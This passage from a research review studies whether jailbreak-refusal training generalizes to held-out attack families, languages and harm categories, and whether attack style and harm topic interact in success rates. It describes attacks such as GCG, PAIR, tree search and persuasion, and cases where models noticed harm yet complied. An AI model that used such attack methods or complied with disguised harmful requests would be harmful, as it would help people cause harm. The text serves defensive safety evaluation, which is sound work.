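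A fixed set of attack prompts also doesn't show how well a defence works when attackers respond to it, as they can in deployment. PAIR is an attack in which a second language model keeps rewriting a request based on the target's answers. The defence trained on plain requests rejected 93.8% of a fixed set of PAIR prompts, averaged over the five models. When PAIR could refine its prompts against the defended models, the rejection rate fell to 81.5%. Samvelyan and colleagues saw a much larger effect when they reran their search against a retrained model. Holding out a family tests whether a defence covers an unfamiliar mechanism, but researchers have to repeat the search to test how well the defence resists an attacker looking for its weak points.

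### Whether a near relative makes the test easy

One objection to holding out a whole family is that its boundaries are partly arbitrary. If a researcher holds out one kind of cipher but leaves a similar one in training, the model may pass by treating the new cipher like the old one, and the researcher could then report success on an "unseen family" that was hardly new.

The results in *AttentionSwitch* can be used to check this. Six of the nine attacks, including GCG, use a model's gradients to search for an effective string of tokens. The human-written jailbreaks and PAIR use readable text instead. The table gives rejection rates averaged over the five models, and its first results column covers the five gradient-based attacks other than GCG.

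| Harmful prompts used to train the defence | Five other string-search attacks | Human-written jailbreaks | PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| **None (no defence)** | 75.0% | 57.2% | 48.9% |
| **Plain requests** | 97.0% | 94.4% | 93.8% |
| **GCG strings** | 98.3% | 93.7% | 92.3% |
| **Human-written jailbreaks** | 98.0% | 98.9% | 98.5% |

After training on GCG strings, the models failed to reject 1.7% of the related string-search attacks and 7.7% of the PAIR prompts. Someone who held out one of the related attacks would report a much better result than someone who held out PAIR. Part of the difference is simply that PAIR is harder to resist, as the row for plain requests shows. But replacing plain requests with GCG strings improved rejection of the related attacks by 1.3 percentage points and brought no improvement on the other two. (The small drops there could be due to chance.)

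The objection has some force, but similarity of mechanism doesn't explain everything. Training on human-written jailbreaks worked almost as well against the string-search attacks as training on GCG strings did, although the two kinds of prompt look nothing alike. The defence may have learned something general about harmful requests in disguise, or it may have learned to refuse anything that looks like a jailbreak. The over-refusal tests can't rule out the second explanation, because they use ordinary questions that sound dangerous, such as how to shoot a goal in football, with no jailbreak text around them.

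Another way to study near relatives is to compare languages. Neuwinger and colleagues turned harmful English prompts into templates, translated them and filled the gaps with new details. They trained models on prompts in 44 languages and tested them on different requests in 60 languages, 16 of which were not used in this training. The table shows attack success rates before and after training, excluding English.

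| | 43 training languages | 16 held-out languages |
|---|---|---|
| **Apertus-8B** | 10.2% → 1.1% | 11.0% → 2.3% |
| **Olmo-3-7B** | 24.3% → 2.8% | 15.1% → 3.3% |
| **Llama-3.1-8B** | 16.0% → 2.0% | 16.0% → 2.1% |

After training, the held-out languages were at most 1.2 points worse than the others. This is a strong result for a developer who wants to protect speakers of languages with little safety data, but the split is a mild version of holding out an attack family. If translation is the family, 43 of its members stayed in training. Some held-out languages also had very close relatives in the training set. Bosnian was held out while Croatian and Serbian were not, and its attack success rates after training were between 0.9% and 1.7% across the three models. For Hausa, which had no close relative in the training set, they were between 3.6% and 6.9%.

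Basque complicates this explanation. It has no known living relatives, yet attack success rates in Basque fell from between 13.7% and 29.2% to between 1.5% and 4.0%. The models may understand Basque better than Hausa. If so, the drop depends on how well a model understands the language, and a related training language is only one source of that understanding.

Along with this improvement, over-refusal in languages other than English rose from 2.7% to 19.8% for Olmo. It rose only slightly for Llama and fell for Apertus. These figures may be too high, because human raters agreed with only 65% of the labels that marked prompts as harmless.

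Removing every language except English from safety training would come closer to holding out a whole attack family. Released models give a rough idea of what might happen, though the researchers didn't control their training data. Olmo-3.1-32B gave harmful answers to none of the original English requests but to 13.7% of the translated ones. Llama-3.3-70B's rate was lower in translation (5.3%) than in English (13.0%), so less familiar wording is evidently not always more dangerous.

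Even a close variant of an attack can have a different success rate. Neuwinger and colleagues paraphrased their templates and tested the paraphrases on seven released models. Paraphrases of adversarial scenarios succeeded more often than the originals against all seven, by up to 3.7 points, but paraphrases of plain requests had no such advantage. The researchers suggest this is because paraphrasing a plain request mostly restates it, while paraphrasing a scenario changes the framing that makes the attack work.

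When it is unclear how broadly to define an attack family, a researcher can hold out groups of different sizes. One run might leave out Bosnian, another all the South Slavic languages, and a third every language but English, with the same amount of training data each time. If attack success in Bosnian is low in the first two runs and rises only in the third, training on closely related languages wasn't what made the first test easy.

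### What a failure leaves undecided

Suppose a model has had no refusal training on encoded requests and gives harmful answers to 30% of them. The researcher can tell from this rate that the model's refusals didn't fully generalize to encoded requests, but not where the process failed.

The model may have failed to decode the request. It would then struggle to give specific harmful help, but a lenient judge might still count its confused answer as a successful attack. This is one reason the measured success of the translation attack studied by Nguyen and colleagues depended so heavily on the judge. With a stricter judge, poor decoding makes a model look safe, but a more capable successor might read the same code easily and give the harmful answer.

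The model may also decode the request well enough to answer it without treating it as harmful. This seems to happen in Jain and colleagues' artificial language, where the network carries out an unsafe operation even though its activations resemble those for safe inputs.

The model may also notice the harm and comply anyway. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found examples of this in the o1 models. In successful past-tense attacks, the possibility that the request was harmful was mentioned in the summary of the model's reasoning, but the model often answered because the question was about history.

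To narrow down the cause, the researcher can give the model harmless requests in the same code to see whether it can read them. The researcher can also ask it, in a separate conversation, to decode the harmful request and say whether answering would be dangerous. If it can't, it probably didn't recognize the harm while answering either. A correct reply is harder to interpret because the question itself may have prompted the model to look for harm. In that case, the researcher may need to examine the model's internal signals of harm and refusal.

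As with the combination penalty, comparison with a second model trained on the held-out family shows how much of the failure rate is due to leaving that family out. In *AttentionSwitch*, 5.6% of human-written jailbreaks got through when the defence was trained on plain requests, compared with 1.1% when it was trained on the same number of human-written jailbreaks. Leaving out the family thus raised the failure rate by about 4.5 percentage points. This difference doesn't show what the model learns from the family, because the examples could teach it to recognize harm in a new form or to refuse whenever it sees that form.

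The developer's next step depends on the cause of the failure. If the model didn't detect the harm, it is sensible to add training examples in the missing style, along with benign ones so that the model doesn't refuse every request in that style. If it detected the harm but treated a historical question as acceptable, the developer has to decide how much detail such an answer should contain. Training the model to refuse past-tense questions before settling that could stop it from answering legitimate questions about history.

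## The case for holding out a whole harm category

Developers can't foresee every harm, just as they can't foresee every attack. A safety policy lists the harms its writers thought of, and safety training tends to follow the list. People will also ask for help with harms that aren't on it, and new technology makes new kinds of harm possible. As Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue in *Emergent Alignment and the Projectability of Ethical Personas*, the longer a model is in use, the more likely it is to encounter morally relevant situations that its training didn't cover.

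Holding out a whole harm category imitates what happens when a model meets a harm that its developer's policy doesn't cover. If the model still refuses requests in the held-out category, the developer has some reason to expect sensible behaviour on harms missing from the policy. If it doesn't, the developer may have to write training examples for each new harm as it appears.

### Two explanations for a pass

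If a model trained to refuse requests about fraud, self-harm and hacking also refuses requests about weapons, safety training may have taught it a general idea of harm, drawn from what the three categories have in common. Or the model may have already learned which things are harmful during pretraining, so that safety training only had to teach it to refuse them.

The behaviour is the same under both explanations, but its limits would differ. If the idea of harm came from pretraining, a small set of examples about almost any harm might be enough, but the model would know little about a harm that hardly anyone had written about. If it came from safety training, the choice of examples should matter a great deal, since a model can learn more about deception and theft than about physical danger from examples of fraud and hacking.

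Refusals in a held-out harm category probably depend on both pretraining and safety training. Examples about harassment can't teach a model that nerve gas kills people, so it has to learn that in pretraining. Safety training can teach the model to treat such facts as reasons to refuse, and holding out a whole harm category tests how far it does this for harms that safety training didn't cover.

A researcher can estimate what pretraining contributed by asking the model, before any safety training, which requests in the held-out category could cause harm. If the model already identifies them accurately, safety training didn't have to teach it to recognize them, though recognizing a harmful request is a separate ability from refusing it.

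### How much one category teaches about the others

Del Pinal and colleagues started with Mistral-7B, a small pretrained model, and fine-tuned it only to be helpful, so that earlier safety training would not affect the test. The fine-tuned model gave harmful answers to 92.1% of 240 harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark.

They then fine-tuned this helpful model on 500 ordinary helpful responses and 500 safety examples. The safety examples came from many categories for the "broad" models, while each "narrow" model saw only examples about harassment or only examples about illegal acts.

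A larger model wrote the safety responses by criticizing the helpful model's harmful answers against a constitution (a written list of ethical principles) and revising them. The researchers used four constitutions, based on consequentialism, duty-based ethics, virtue ethics and subordination to humans. They trained one broad and two narrow models for each constitution, twelve in all.

The held-out category was chemical and biological harm for the harassment models and misinformation for the illegal-acts models. The table gives the percentage of responses that a judge model labeled harmful, with ranges across the four constitutions.

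| Safety examples | Chemical and biological | Misinformation |
|---|---|---|
| **None** | 97.6% | 90.7% |
| **Harassment only** | 31.9–44.3% (held out) | 9.3–51.9% |
| **Illegal acts only** | 4.8–14.3% | 13.3–28.9% (held out) |
| **Broad** | 7.6–13.8% | 3.0–24.1% |

Training on examples about harassment cut harmful answers on chemical and biological requests by more than half. But the harassment models gave harmful answers 18 to 36 percentage points more often than the broad models with the same constitutions. For illegal acts and misinformation, the gap was 5 to 19 points. Every model had 500 safety examples, so these gaps come from which harms the examples covered.

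This test is harder than an ordinary harm-category split. In the sixteen-cell grid, it would be like training on the fraud column alone and testing on weapons. A model trained on three columns would probably do better.

The harm rates also don't show whether the models had begun to refuse harmless chemistry questions. The 500 helpful examples make blanket refusal less likely, but ruling it out would require testing the models on benign counterparts from the held-out category.

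Del Pinal and colleagues explain their results with the persona selection model, a hypothesis that language models learn to imitate many characters in pretraining and that later training selects and refines one of them. On this account, training on the harassment examples selects a decent character, who would also refuse to help with nerve gas. This is close to the view that safety training activates something the model already has.

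The hypothesis was tested by asking the models whether they would endorse ethical statements. The consequentialist model trained on harassment requests gave the utilitarian answer to 84% of the items about utilitarianism and the duty-based answer to 32% of the items about duty. The corresponding figures were 35% and 96% for the duty-based model trained on harassment requests, and 61% and 63% before safety training.

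The harassment examples clearly changed more than the refusal rate. It's less clear that they selected a character the models had learned in pretraining. The training responses often gave consequentialist or duty-based reasons for refusing, and the models may have learned this reasoning from them. The reasons may also have helped refusals spread to other harms, in which case training on refusals without reasons would generalize less.

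The study also gives some evidence that a test on familiar harms can favour the wrong training method. Among the broad models, the one based on virtue ethics had a lower overall harm rate than the consequentialist one (4.4% against 7.8%). Among the models trained only on harassment, the virtue ethics model had the higher rate (22.0% against 18.5%). The study reports that the second difference is statistically significant, but its test treats five responses to each request as independent, which makes a small gap look more certain than it is.

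How well refusals carry over also depends on which category the model trains on. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024) tested this with circuit breakers, a different kind of defence that changes a model's internal activations when it starts to produce harmful text, so that it can't continue usefully. The researchers divided their training data into six harm categories, trained a separate Llama-3-8B model on each, and tested every model on all the categories, averaging results over the same six attacks.

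Each model resisted attacks well in its own category. Its resistance in other categories depended largely on how similar they were to the one it was trained on. Training on "Harmful and Illegal Activities" carried over better than training on cybercrime. The first category is broader and covers more kinds of harm, but it may also include requests that belong in the other categories. Unless the six training sets were the same size, it may also have had more examples.

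A training set may include a harm category but have few examples of it. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) sorted training and test prompts by harm category and compared rare categories with common ones. The table gives average harmful response rates for three models after standard preference optimization and after the paper's method, which trains in stages.

| | Standard training | Staged training |
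|---|---|---|
| **Categories below 5% of training data** | 29.7% | 7.5% |
| **Other categories** | 16.5% | 4.4% |

The rare categories made up 14.0% of the training prompts but 38.6% of the test prompts, so poor results on them had a large effect on the overall score. They may be harder for reasons unrelated to rarity, and only a run with more examples of them could settle that. But the training method mattered more than the category's share of the data, since rare categories did better under staged training than common ones did under standard training. A researcher who reports a failure on a held-out category should check whether a better training method would reduce it before concluding that the category needs its own examples.

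### What the categories share inside a model

If a model handles all harms in much the same way internally, a defence built from one category should work on the others. Wei, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift*, using LLaVA-1.5-7B, which accepts pictures as well as text. Adding a picture to a harmful written request can make such a model more likely to comply.

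The researchers recorded the model's activations for 50 harmful requests that it answered and 50 that it refused. The difference between the average activations for the two groups gives a "jailbreak direction", which describes how the model's internal state changes when it complies instead of refusing. Their defence, which needs no retraining, measures how far a picture has moved the activations in this direction and subtracts the movement if it exceeds a threshold.

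They estimated a direction from each of five harm categories and tested it on the other four. Each row of the table gives attack success rates in percent for one tested category, first with no defence and then with each direction. The main direction comes from samples of the whole dataset.

| Tested category | No defence | Main direction | From animal harm | From financial harm | From privacy | From self-harm | From violence |
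|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Animal harm** | 76.7 | 4.0 | – | 6.4 | 5.9 | 3.8 | 4.1 |
| **Financial harm** | 90.7 | 23.3 | 25.4 | – | 19.8 | 24.6 | 21.8 |
| **Privacy** | 85.3 | 11.3 | 13.8 | 10.9 | – | 13.1 | 12.5 |
| **Self-harm** | 80.0 | 8.7 | 10.6 | 10.2 | 9.5 | – | 7.6 |
| **Violence** | 92.0 | 14.0 | 14.7 | 15.2 | 14.3 | 13.0 | – |

Averaged over the four unseen categories, each direction came within 1.8 percentage points of the main one. Some individual pairs of direction and category were weaker. With the direction from animal harm, 13.8% of privacy requests succeeded, against 11.3% with the main direction, and 25.4% of financial requests succeeded, against 23.3%. But about a fifth or more of the financial requests succeeded whichever direction the defence used, so most of the weakness on financial harm comes from the category itself and not from a failure to transfer.

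This is strong evidence that refusals in one model share a common form across these five categories. It doesn't show that learning to refuse one kind of harm teaches a model to refuse another, because LLaVA already refused some requests in every category before the defence was added. The defence may therefore be restoring refusals the model already had. In a harm-category split, safety training would not have taught the model to refuse requests in the held-out category, so the defence would have no such refusals to restore.

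In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) found a similar overlap in the weights that help a model produce harmful text. They collected harmful answers from jailbroken models, estimated how much each weight contributed to those answers, and set the most important ones to zero unless harmless tasks also depended on them. Removing at most about one weight in 100,000 greatly reduced harmful answers. Weights identified from malware requests alone also mattered for hate speech, adult content and instructions for physical harm.

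Their comparison of models before and after safety training gives evidence about where this overlap comes from. In trained models, removing weights eliminated much of the ability to give harmful answers with little damage to other abilities, while in pretrained models the two were harder to separate. In successive versions of OLMo-3-7B, an open model, the separation grew during training. When the researchers had also disabled refusal, removing the weights still worked only from the preference-optimization stage onwards.

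This suggests that safety training reorganizes how a model produces harmful text as well as switching refusal on. Orgad and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully separate the effect of safety training from that of further training in general. Their models had also received their developers' ordinary safety training, so the overlap may depend on training that covers many kinds of harm. Repeating the analysis on a model whose safety training left out one category would test this.

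Harm categories also have something of their own. Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026) isolate it in *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety*. For each of eleven categories, they compared a model's activations on harmful prompts and closely matched harmless ones. The average difference is the category's harm vector, v_c. The same calculation on prompts from all the categories gives a general harm vector, v_g. They then subtracted the shared part:

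r_c = v_c − (v_c · u) u, where u = v_g / ‖v_g‖.

The unit vector u points in the general harm direction, and the remainder, r_c, has no component in that direction. To test whether r_c still carries information about harm, the researchers added it to the model's activations on harmless instructions and asked the model whether the instructions could cause harm.

For hate and harassment, and for adult content, the answer often changed to yes in all three models. For several other categories, including fraud and malware, it changed little or not at all. The order of the categories was very similar across models, with rank correlations from 0.89 to 0.97. The order was less similar when the researchers measured refusals instead, with correlations from 0.59 to 0.80.

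A category with a strong signal of its own may lose more when training leaves it out, because refusals learned from other categories would rely mainly on the shared signal. This prediction is untested, because Park and colleagues didn't retrain any models. They also kept only pairs in which the model refused the harmful prompt and answered the harmless one, so their vectors may partly reflect refusal. The signals also interact, since adding a category's remainder at one layer usually strengthened the general harm signal at later layers. Holding out each category in turn would show whether those with the strongest signals of their own lose the most.

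### An unfamiliar harm or a disputed one

A new topic can change what the model should do with a request, while putting a request for a scam letter into code does not. Training a model to refuse fraud, weapons and hacking doesn't teach it how to handle erotic fiction, for example, and people disagree about whether a model should refuse to write that. If the model complies, it may have missed a harm, or its developer's policy may differ from the benchmark's.

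Copyright raises this problem in practice. HarmBench has a copyright category, but Del Pinal and colleagues left it out because even their broad models did badly on it, as did larger models with full safety training. They suggest that their training requests probably lacked good copyright examples, but that the constitutions might also be at fault. A developer can add examples if they are missing, but if the constitutions are at fault, the developer has to decide what the model should do about copyright before training it.

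A general idea of harm may also do little to help a model recognize copyright violations. Whether a model may reproduce a poem can depend on when the poet died, and the request need not look dangerous. Leaving copyright out makes the harm rates easier to interpret, but it removes a category where refusals may be especially unlikely to carry over. Good results on chemical weapons and misinformation don't show that refusals would extend to harms like copyright violation.

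The categories that Park and colleagues used include political campaigning and tailored financial advice, with subcategories such as lobbying and retirement planning. Many developers would want a model to help with both. The paired prompts partly address this by making one version of each request worse. In the campaigning example, the harmful version impersonates a candidate. In the financial example, it asks for a plan to put all of someone's savings into a single speculative stock. That is a bad idea, but a good answer might explain the risk instead of refusing.

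Before the experiment, the researcher can ask several people to judge each held-out request against the developer's policy. The attack success rate on requests they all think the model should refuse is then a cleaner measure of missing generalization. The researcher should report results for disputed requests separately, since a high rate there may reflect an unclear policy. Training on the disputed category and testing again can't distinguish between these two explanations, because a model can learn to refuse harmless requests too.

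### The same harm under another name

Removing a category by name may not remove its content from the training data. In the list that Park and colleagues used, weapons come under illegal activity, but making weapons comes under physical harm. Fraud has its own category, while financial fraud and investment scams come under economic harm. Holding out only the fraud category would leave many requests for help with fraud in the training data.

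Del Pinal and colleagues checked for this kind of overlap by using two language models to screen 700 candidate prompts about harassment for chemical or biological content. They removed the two prompts that were flagged. The same check found no misinformation among 700 prompts about illegal acts. Mislabeled training prompts are therefore unlikely to explain much of the improvement on the held-out categories.

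The check doesn't cover the other results in their table. Models trained only on illegal acts did about as well on chemical and biological requests as the broad models, but the researchers had screened that training set only for misinformation. One of their sample prompts in the chemical and biological category asks where to buy party drugs, which could equally count as a request about an illegal act. Overlap between the two categories may therefore explain much of the low harm rate of 4.8–14.3%.

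But overlap doesn't explain every successful transfer. Orgad and colleagues also excluded prompts that belonged to both the source and test categories, such as requests for malware that steals personal data, and still found that the weights from one category mattered for others.

Screening should remove requests for the held-out harm from the training data, but not everything that resembles it. Suppose the held-out category is misinformation. Many illegal acts also involve deception, so a model trained to refuse them may learn not to help deceive people. If it then refuses to write misinformation for that reason, it has generalized in the way the test is meant to detect. A refusal learned from requests for false news stories labeled "illegal acts" would not show this, because the model would have been trained on the held-out harm.

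*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* uses a check that could help show whether a held-out category is new. It converts each prompt into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then trains a simple classifier to tell training prompts from test prompts. For comparison, it also trains a classifier to tell apart two random halves of the training data. If a classifier can't distinguish a held-out category from the training categories any better than it can distinguish the random halves, the category is hardly new.

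Even when the classifier easily separates held-out requests from training prompts, a few held-out requests may closely match something in training. The researcher can find these by comparing each held-out request with the most similar training prompt, and report attack success separately for near and distant requests. If the model refuses the near ones and answers the distant ones, the category average will overstate how often it refuses requests unlike those in training.

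## Whether attack style and harm topic interact

Testing combinations of attack style and harm topic is more useful if the two interact, meaning that a model does much better or worse on some pairings than expected from its results on the style and the topic separately. Otherwise, for example, a developer could work out the failure rate on role-play requests about weapons from how well the model handles role play in general and weapons in general, and testing the pairing would add little.

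### An additive model of attack success

The simplest way to predict a cell from its row and column is to add up their separate effects:

logit p(s, t) = m + a(s) + b(t).

Here p(s, t) is the attack success rate for style s and topic t, and logit p is its log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). The log-odds are 0 at a rate of 50%, about −2.2 at 10% and −4.6 at 1%. The number m is the average level across the grid, a(s) is the amount by which a style raises or lowers it, and b(t) does the same for a topic. The style effects sum to zero, as do the topic effects. The interaction is whatever remains in a cell after subtracting all three numbers:

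interaction(s, t) = logit p(s, t) − m − a(s) − b(t).

If the interactions are all close to zero, seven numbers describe all sixteen cells of the grid: the average level, three style effects and three topic effects. The fourth effect of each kind follows from the other three. The 924 pairings in SORRY-Bench would need only 64 numbers.

A two-by-two example shows how to calculate an interaction. The rates are invented.

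| | Fraud | Weapons |
|---|---|---|
| **Plain request** | 10% | 1% |
| **Role play** | 30% | 12% |

Role play raises the log-odds from −2.20 to −0.85 for fraud, an increase of 1.35, and from −4.60 to −1.99 for weapons, an increase of 2.60. The difference between these increases, 1.25, measures the interaction in the table as a whole. The additive model spreads this difference over the four cells, so each cell differs from its predicted value by a quarter of it, or 0.31. If role play had raised the log-odds for weapons by only 1.35, the rate for weapons with role play would have been 3.7% instead of 12%.

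The comparison reverses when the effect is measured in percentage points. Role play raises the rate of harmful answers by 20 points for fraud and only 11 for weapons, so it seems to work less well on weapons. Both calculations are correct, because role play adds more harmful answers about fraud but multiplies the odds of a harmful answer by 13.5 for weapons and by only 3.9 for fraud.

Counting harmful answers requires percentage points, but log-odds are safer for predicting untested cells. Adding percentage points can give impossible results, such as 110% for a style that adds 20 points to a topic already at 90%. Style and topic interact on either scale if the ranking of styles changes with the topic, for example if role play succeeds more often than encoding on fraud but less often on weapons.

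All of this describes one finished model, while the combination penalty compares two training runs. If a model failed on 12% of role-play requests about weapons whether or not training included that cell, the interaction would be 1.25 and the penalty zero. If the rate were instead 3.7% without the cell in training, as the additive model predicts, and 1% with it, the model trained without the cell would show no interaction, but the penalty would be 2.7 points. Results from one model can therefore show which pairings are unusually weak, but not whether missing training data made them weak.

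### Eleven hazards with and without attacks

In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple and colleagues tested eight open-weight systems on 264 harmful requests, 24 for each of eleven hazard categories. They sent each request both in plain form and rewritten with jailbreak attacks. They built twelve attacks but dropped one from the results because of a problem with their automated judge. Across all systems and hazards, the share of unsafe responses rose from 11.08% for plain requests to 18.65% under attack. The log-odds in the last column are calculated from the published rates.

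| Hazard | Plain | Under attack | Change in points | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Violent Crimes** | 1.56% | 16.67% | +15.11 | +2.5 |
| **Indiscriminate Weapons** | 3.65% | 17.85% | +14.20 | +1.7 |
| **Child Sexual Exploitation** | 5.21% | 14.78% | +9.57 | +1.1 |
| **Sex-Related Crimes** | 7.29% | 16.87% | +9.58 | +0.9 |
| **Non-Violent Crimes** | 8.85% | 20.45% | +11.59 | +1.0 |
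| **Defamation** | 11.46% | 19.74% | +8.29 | +0.6 |
| **Intellectual Property** | 14.06% | 22.66% | +8.60 | +0.6 |
| **Suicide & Self-Harm** | 14.06% | 16.05% | +1.99 | +0.2 |
| **Hate** | 17.71% | 21.79% | +4.08 | +0.3 |
| **Privacy** | 17.71% | 20.60% | +2.89 | +0.2 |
| **Sexual Content** | 20.31% | 17.67% | −2.64 | −0.2 |

The pattern is the same on both scales. The attacks had the largest effect on the hazards that the systems handled best when prompts were plain, and they almost erased the differences between hazards. The overall rate rose by about 0.6 in log-odds. If every hazard had risen by that amount, Violent Crimes would have reached only 2.8% and Sexual Content 32%, but the two ended up one percentage point apart.

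Maple and colleagues explain this by noting that attacks have the most refusal behaviour to bypass on the hazards that systems refuse most often. Failure to decode requests may also contribute. Maple and colleagues suggest that encoding attacks may have had little success because weaker systems couldn't decode them. A system that misreads a request won't give a harmful answer it would otherwise have given, which could lower the rate of harmful answers by up to 20 points for Sexual Content but by at most 1.56 for Violent Crimes.

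The table compares attack with no attack and combines all attack styles in one column, so it can't show whether role play works better on one hazard and encoding on another. Maple and colleagues report rates for each kind of attack, averaged over hazards. Role play and templates reached 35.7%, and wrappers, which place a request inside a structured format, reached 32.8%. Encodings, direct instructions to ignore the rules and small changes to the text all had rates between 12.0% and 14.9%. But the results don't include rates for each combination of attack and hazard, and the record of which attacks were applied to which requests is secret.

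Row and column averages aren't enough to tell whether attack style and harm topic interact. A grid with 20% in all four cells has no interaction, while a grid with 10% and 30% in the first row and 30% and 10% in the second has a large one. Every row and column in both grids averages 20%.

Some of the contrast between hazards could also be noise. Each plain rate comes from 24 requests to eight systems, or 192 responses, so a rate of 1.56% is only three responses. If the true plain rate for Violent Crimes were twice as high, the increase in log-odds would be 1.8 instead of 2.5, still far from the result for Sexual Content. The 24 requests also aren't a random sample of each hazard, although the same ones are used with and without attacks, so an unusually easy set wouldn't raise only one of the two rates.

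Judging errors are harder to dismiss. On a set of responses that people had labeled, the automated judge marked 37.9% of safe responses as unsafe and 16.4% of unsafe ones as safe. It can't be wrong about 37.9% of safe responses across the whole benchmark, because it would then mark at least 37.9% of all responses as unsafe, and the highest rate in the table is 22.66%. It must make far fewer errors on some kinds of response, probably including clear refusals, than on others. If attacks produce more of the responses it misjudges, part of the increase in the unsafe rate under attack is a scoring error. This would affect Violent Crimes most, since nearly all the responses to plain prompts there were safe.

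### A red-team study that reports single cells

*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) provides much better evidence. It tested attacks on three Anthropic models, Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, using 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories, and reports the success rate for each pairing of technique and category. An attack counted as successful if at least four of five judge models rated the response as harmful.

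Two techniques covered every request on all three models. In tree search, an attacker model writes several versions of a request and develops the most promising ones in response to the target's answers. In one-shot persuasion, the attacker model rewrites the request once, without feedback, for example by appealing to authority. The table shows some of the cells.

| | Tree search | Persuasion | Difference in log-odds |
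|---|---|---|---|
| **Opus 4.8, cybersecurity** | 11.4% | 7.0% | 0.5 |
| **Opus 4.8, criminal and economic** | 11.5% | 4.9% | 0.9 |
| **Opus 4.8, child safety** | 18.6% | 2.9% | 2.0 |
| **Fable 5.1, information and politics** | 9.7% | 4.7% | 0.8 |
| **Fable 5.1, child safety** | 5.5% | 4.6% | 0.2 |
| **Fable 5.1, criminal and economic** | 11.3% | 15.7% | −0.4 |

Under the additive model, the difference between tree search and persuasion for a given language model would be the same in every harm category. For Opus 4.8, tree search's advantage in log-odds is 1.5 greater for child safety than for cybersecurity, with a 95% margin of error of about 0.6. For Fable 5.1, persuasion works better on criminal and economic requests, while tree search works better on information and politics.

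These are some of the most striking cells, and any grid will have a few large differences by chance. A chi-square test on all ten categories accounts for this. If the true differences were equal across categories, the statistic would usually be below 17. The published counts give about 32 for Opus 4.8 and 27 for Fable 5.1, so chance probably doesn't explain the result for either model. But child safety accounts for most of the interaction in Opus 4.8. Without it, the statistic falls to about 14, which chance could produce. Fable 5 is hard to assess this way because persuasion succeeded on only 33 of the 7,826 requests, and never in three categories, where the log-odds have no finite value.

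The additive model, fitted separately to Opus 4.8 and Fable 5.1, still comes within about three percentage points of every published rate for these two techniques. At such low rates, however, three points can be a large relative error. For persuasion on child safety, the fitted rate for Opus 4.8 is 6.0%, about twice the actual 2.9%.

A third technique, the rewriting attack PAIR, produced a stronger interaction, even though it works much like tree search. Against Opus 4.8, tree search succeeded about as often on criminal and economic requests (11.5%) as on cybersecurity requests (11.4%). An additive model on either scale would therefore predict nearly equal rates for PAIR, but PAIR succeeded on 4.8% of criminal and economic requests and 18.5% of cybersecurity requests. The counts are large enough that chance is an unlikely explanation. Franco ran PAIR on only part of the full set, but that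 part included nearly all the requests in both categories.

The reason could be the attack rather than the model's refusals. PAIR stops when a fast automated scorer marks an attempt as successful, but the judges confirmed only 15.5% of these reported successes against Opus 4.8, compared with 54.4% for tree search. A false positive can therefore end a PAIR attack before it finds a prompt that works. If the scorer produced more false positives for fraud than for hacking, PAIR would do worse on fraud even if the model resisted both equally well.

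The rows of this grid, such as tree search and PAIR, are procedures for finding a prompt rather than attack styles in the strict sense. They may produce role play for one request and a professional excuse for another. If the attacker model has more knowledge of hacking than of fraud, it may also write more convincing excuses for hacking. Both effects would look like an interaction between attack style and harm topic.

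Franco also tested fixed transformations, such as base64 encoding and splitting a request into pieces, which are closer to attack styles. Against Opus 4.8, they succeeded in only 80 of 46,956 attempts, including 21 on cybersecurity and three on criminal and economic requests. The gap between these two categories is about 2.3 in log-odds, compared with almost zero for tree search, but only 0.4 in percentage points. Franco combined six transformations in these figures, so the 21 successes may come from only one or two of them.

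Empty replies add another uncertainty, because they always count as failed attacks. Opus 4.8 returned text for 91.0% of the tree-search and persuasion attempts, Fable 5 for 56.1% and Fable 5.1 for 76.4%. If a model returned more empty replies for certain pairings, attack success rates there would be lower even if it refused no more often when it did reply. A developer may not mind how an attack fails, but a researcher studying what refusal training teaches needs to distinguish empty replies from refusals.

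### Grids with one prompt per cell

Before interpreting the pattern in a grid, a researcher needs to know how much the rates depend on the choice of prompts. In *Same Model, Different Weakness*, Ford, Van Doren and colleagues (2026) gave 363 harmful scenarios to four models that accept images as well as text, in English and Mexican Spanish, and had people rate the responses. After accounting for model, language, attack technique and harm category, they found that prompts still differed in log-odds of success with a standard deviation of 1.74. An increase of one standard deviation would raise a prompt's chance of success from 10% to 39%.

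If each cell of a two-by-two table contains n different prompts, this variation alone gives the interaction a standard deviation of

2 × 1.74 / √n.

That is about 3.5 with one prompt per cell, 0.7 with 24 and 0.35 with 100. A researcher would need about 30 prompts per cell to measure the invented example's interaction of 1.25 with a margin of error no larger than 1.25. Restating the same underlying requests in every style reduces this number, because a request that is unusually easy to answer raises the rates in all its rows. These figures are rough, since prompts may vary less on other models and benchmarks.

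Ford and colleagues also found that the effect of a technique can depend on the language of the prompt. The odds of success for role play in Spanish were 0.45 times those in English, a larger drop than for the other techniques. But they didn't analyze whether a technique's effect also depends on harm category. Their data could support a rough test of this, with six named techniques, three harm categories and an average of about 20 scenarios per combination.

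The grids from automated prompt searches provide very little evidence about whether attack style and harm topic interact. Rainbow Teaming keeps only the most effective prompt for each cell, meaning each combination of style and topic, and its final success rate of about 92% against Llama 2-chat 7B leaves little room for cells to differ. The search also spends more effort on cells where it has had less success, which tends to remove the differences that would reveal an interaction.

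Kim, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety*, used the same kind of search to collect training prompts for TARS, a method that teaches a model to reason about safety before it answers. They extended the grid to twelve styles by adding gibberish and code. Their heatmap of the 120 cells shows higher success rates after 1,000 steps of one run than at its start. Each cell has only one prompt, so a difference between two cells may reflect those particular prompts rather than their styles and topics. Kim and colleagues repeated the search until they had 800 prompts, which takes about seven runs. Averaging the heatmaps from all the runs would help, but the interaction in a two-by-two table would still have a standard deviation of about 1.3.

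### Borrowing prompts from other cells

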